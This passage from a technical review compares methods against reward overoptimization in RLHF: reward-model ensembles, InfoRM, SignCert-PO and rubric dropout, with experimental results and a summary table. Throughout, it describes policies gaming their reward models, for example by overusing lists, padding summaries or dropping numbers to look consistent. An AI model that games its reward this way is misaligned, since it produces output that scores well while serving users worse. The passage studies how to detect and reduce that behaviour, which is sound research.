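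In a summarization test, best-of-n outputs chosen using ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's outputs 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the outputs. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell as the reward used to train the policy rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

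Ensembles of reward models did not stop exploits that all the members scored highly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, all the members gave higher scores to short summaries that left out numbers.

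*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a matching result for the average of k independently drawn reward models. As k grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn if optimized against the mean of all such models, and the difference shrinks like 1/√k. Averaging cancels errors that vary between models but not errors they share. The guarantee is weak for small ensembles because its constant can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β when rewards are at most R in absolute value. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸.

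Members of an ensemble usually train on the same comparisons, so they can pick up the same chance patterns as well as the same biases. In Zhu and colleagues' example, all five reward models would train on the one comparison between A and C, which C won. Coste and colleagues' gains with wrong labels suggest that the same mistakes often affect the models differently, but this isn't guaranteed. A developer could give each member separate comparisons, so that each comparison affects only one member. But each member would then have less data, and Coste and colleagues decided against training on less data because it raises each model's validation loss.

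### Discarding irrelevant information

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to keep the reward model from using features that have nothing to do with preference. Their model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, adds random noise to them and computes the reward from the result. Training maximizes

information about the preference − β × other information about the response

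where β is a separate setting from the KL penalty. In practice, the second term is a penalty for representations that stray from a standard normal distribution.

The bottleneck's noise resembles a privacy mechanism, but it limits what the model uses from each response it scores, whereas differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about its training comparisons. The bottleneck doesn't cap any comparison's influence. It also doesn't push the model to discard a bias that annotators share, because length helps predict the choices of annotators who really do favour longer answers.

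A second component subtracts a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the distance between a response's representation in InfoRM and those of the starting model's responses. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had unusual representations, far from those of the starting model's responses. Like ITP, this method is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids relying on high scores where the reward model has little support.

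The researchers tested InfoRM on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the same model trained with a standard reward model, lost 13.9% and tied the rest. Against Llama2-7B trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%.

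On some prompts, a standard reward model was harder to beat when it was used with a KL penalty. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against that baseline and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Miao and colleagues' method can therefore improve answers, but part of its advantage over a standard reward model comes from comparisons in which that model was optimized without a KL penalty.

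### Distrusting fragile updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns from the reward model but leaves the reward model itself unchanged. The method builds on GRPO, which calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group from its own reward. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

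The method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse that direction. The answer is

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average

It then multiplies each advantage by 1 − t/radius, where t is a tolerance. A response with a radius of 10t keeps 90% of its effect, and one with a radius of 2t keeps half. If the radius is below t, the factor is negative and the update reverses.

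The stability bound lets us convert this radius into a number of comparisons. In the regularized model with λ = 0.01 and 64,832 comparisons, one comparison moves the final layer by at most 0.006. If a response has an advantage of 0.5 and its features lie at a distance of 1 from the average, its radius is 0.5, so more than 80 comparisons would have to change to reverse the update. SignCert-PO doesn't provide this guarantee itself, because it sets t from the spread of radii in each batch, and the radius doesn't account for how the comparisons shaped the rest of the network.

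A shared bias can also produce a large radius. If thousands of annotators favour caveats, answers with caveats may have a positive advantage too large for a small change to reverse. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, but a wrong sign isn't necessarily easy to reverse.

In tests on summarization and general instructions, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, as measured by a gold model. The other methods included ordinary reinforcement learning and an ensemble that penalized disagreement. SignCert-PO needs neither extra reward models nor access to the original comparisons, so a developer can use it with a reward model that someone else trained.

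### Changing the criteria at every step

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge checks for each response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found overoptimization with rubrics too. They trained policies with a weaker judge and graded them every 20 training steps with a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%.

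One remedy removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Meeting any one criterion, such as "well-organized", then no longer raises the reward at every step. This limits reliance on single criteria much as differential privacy limits reliance on single comparisons, but without a formal guarantee.

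Duplicate criteria weaken the protection, as duplicates do under group privacy. If three criteria express the same requirement and the method drops each independently with probability 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. At the same dropout rate, this variant raised the stronger judge's score further.

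With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. On medical questions, the gain was 2 points for the same model, 3 points for one with 4 billion parameters and zero for the smallest model.

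Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. On the science questions, the policy trained without it peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have helped more than continuing with dropout. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token. Yang and colleagues' experiments didn't involve human comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about overfitting to preference data.

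### How the methods compare

None of these experiments included a differentially private reward model, and they used different judges, so we can't tell from their results which method protects the true reward best. The guarantee in the table is a worst-case limit on the influence of one comparison.

| Method | Guarantee | Error from finite data | Shared bias | Main cost | Evidence on true reward |
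|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Yes | Limits memorization, but noise adds error | Remains | Lower accuracy | No reduction in overoptimization shown |
| Penalty on large weights, frozen body | Yes | Limits memorization | Remains | Shrinks real preferences | Theory only |
| Influence functions | No | Can find harmful labels | Can find a suspected bias | Trusted validation data | Reward-model accuracy only |
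| Ensembles | No | Reduce errors that differ between models | Remains | Several reward models | Higher gold reward, but shared exploits remain |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | No | Aims to remove irrelevant features | Remains if it predicts choices | A specially trained reward model | GPT-4 usually prefers its answers |
| SignCert-PO | No | Weakens fragile updates | Remains if the reward model is confident | Little extra computation | Best gold win rate in most settings |
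| Rubric dropout | No | Untested on comparisons | Remains if many criteria share it | No extra judge calls | Up to 7 points higher with a stronger judge |
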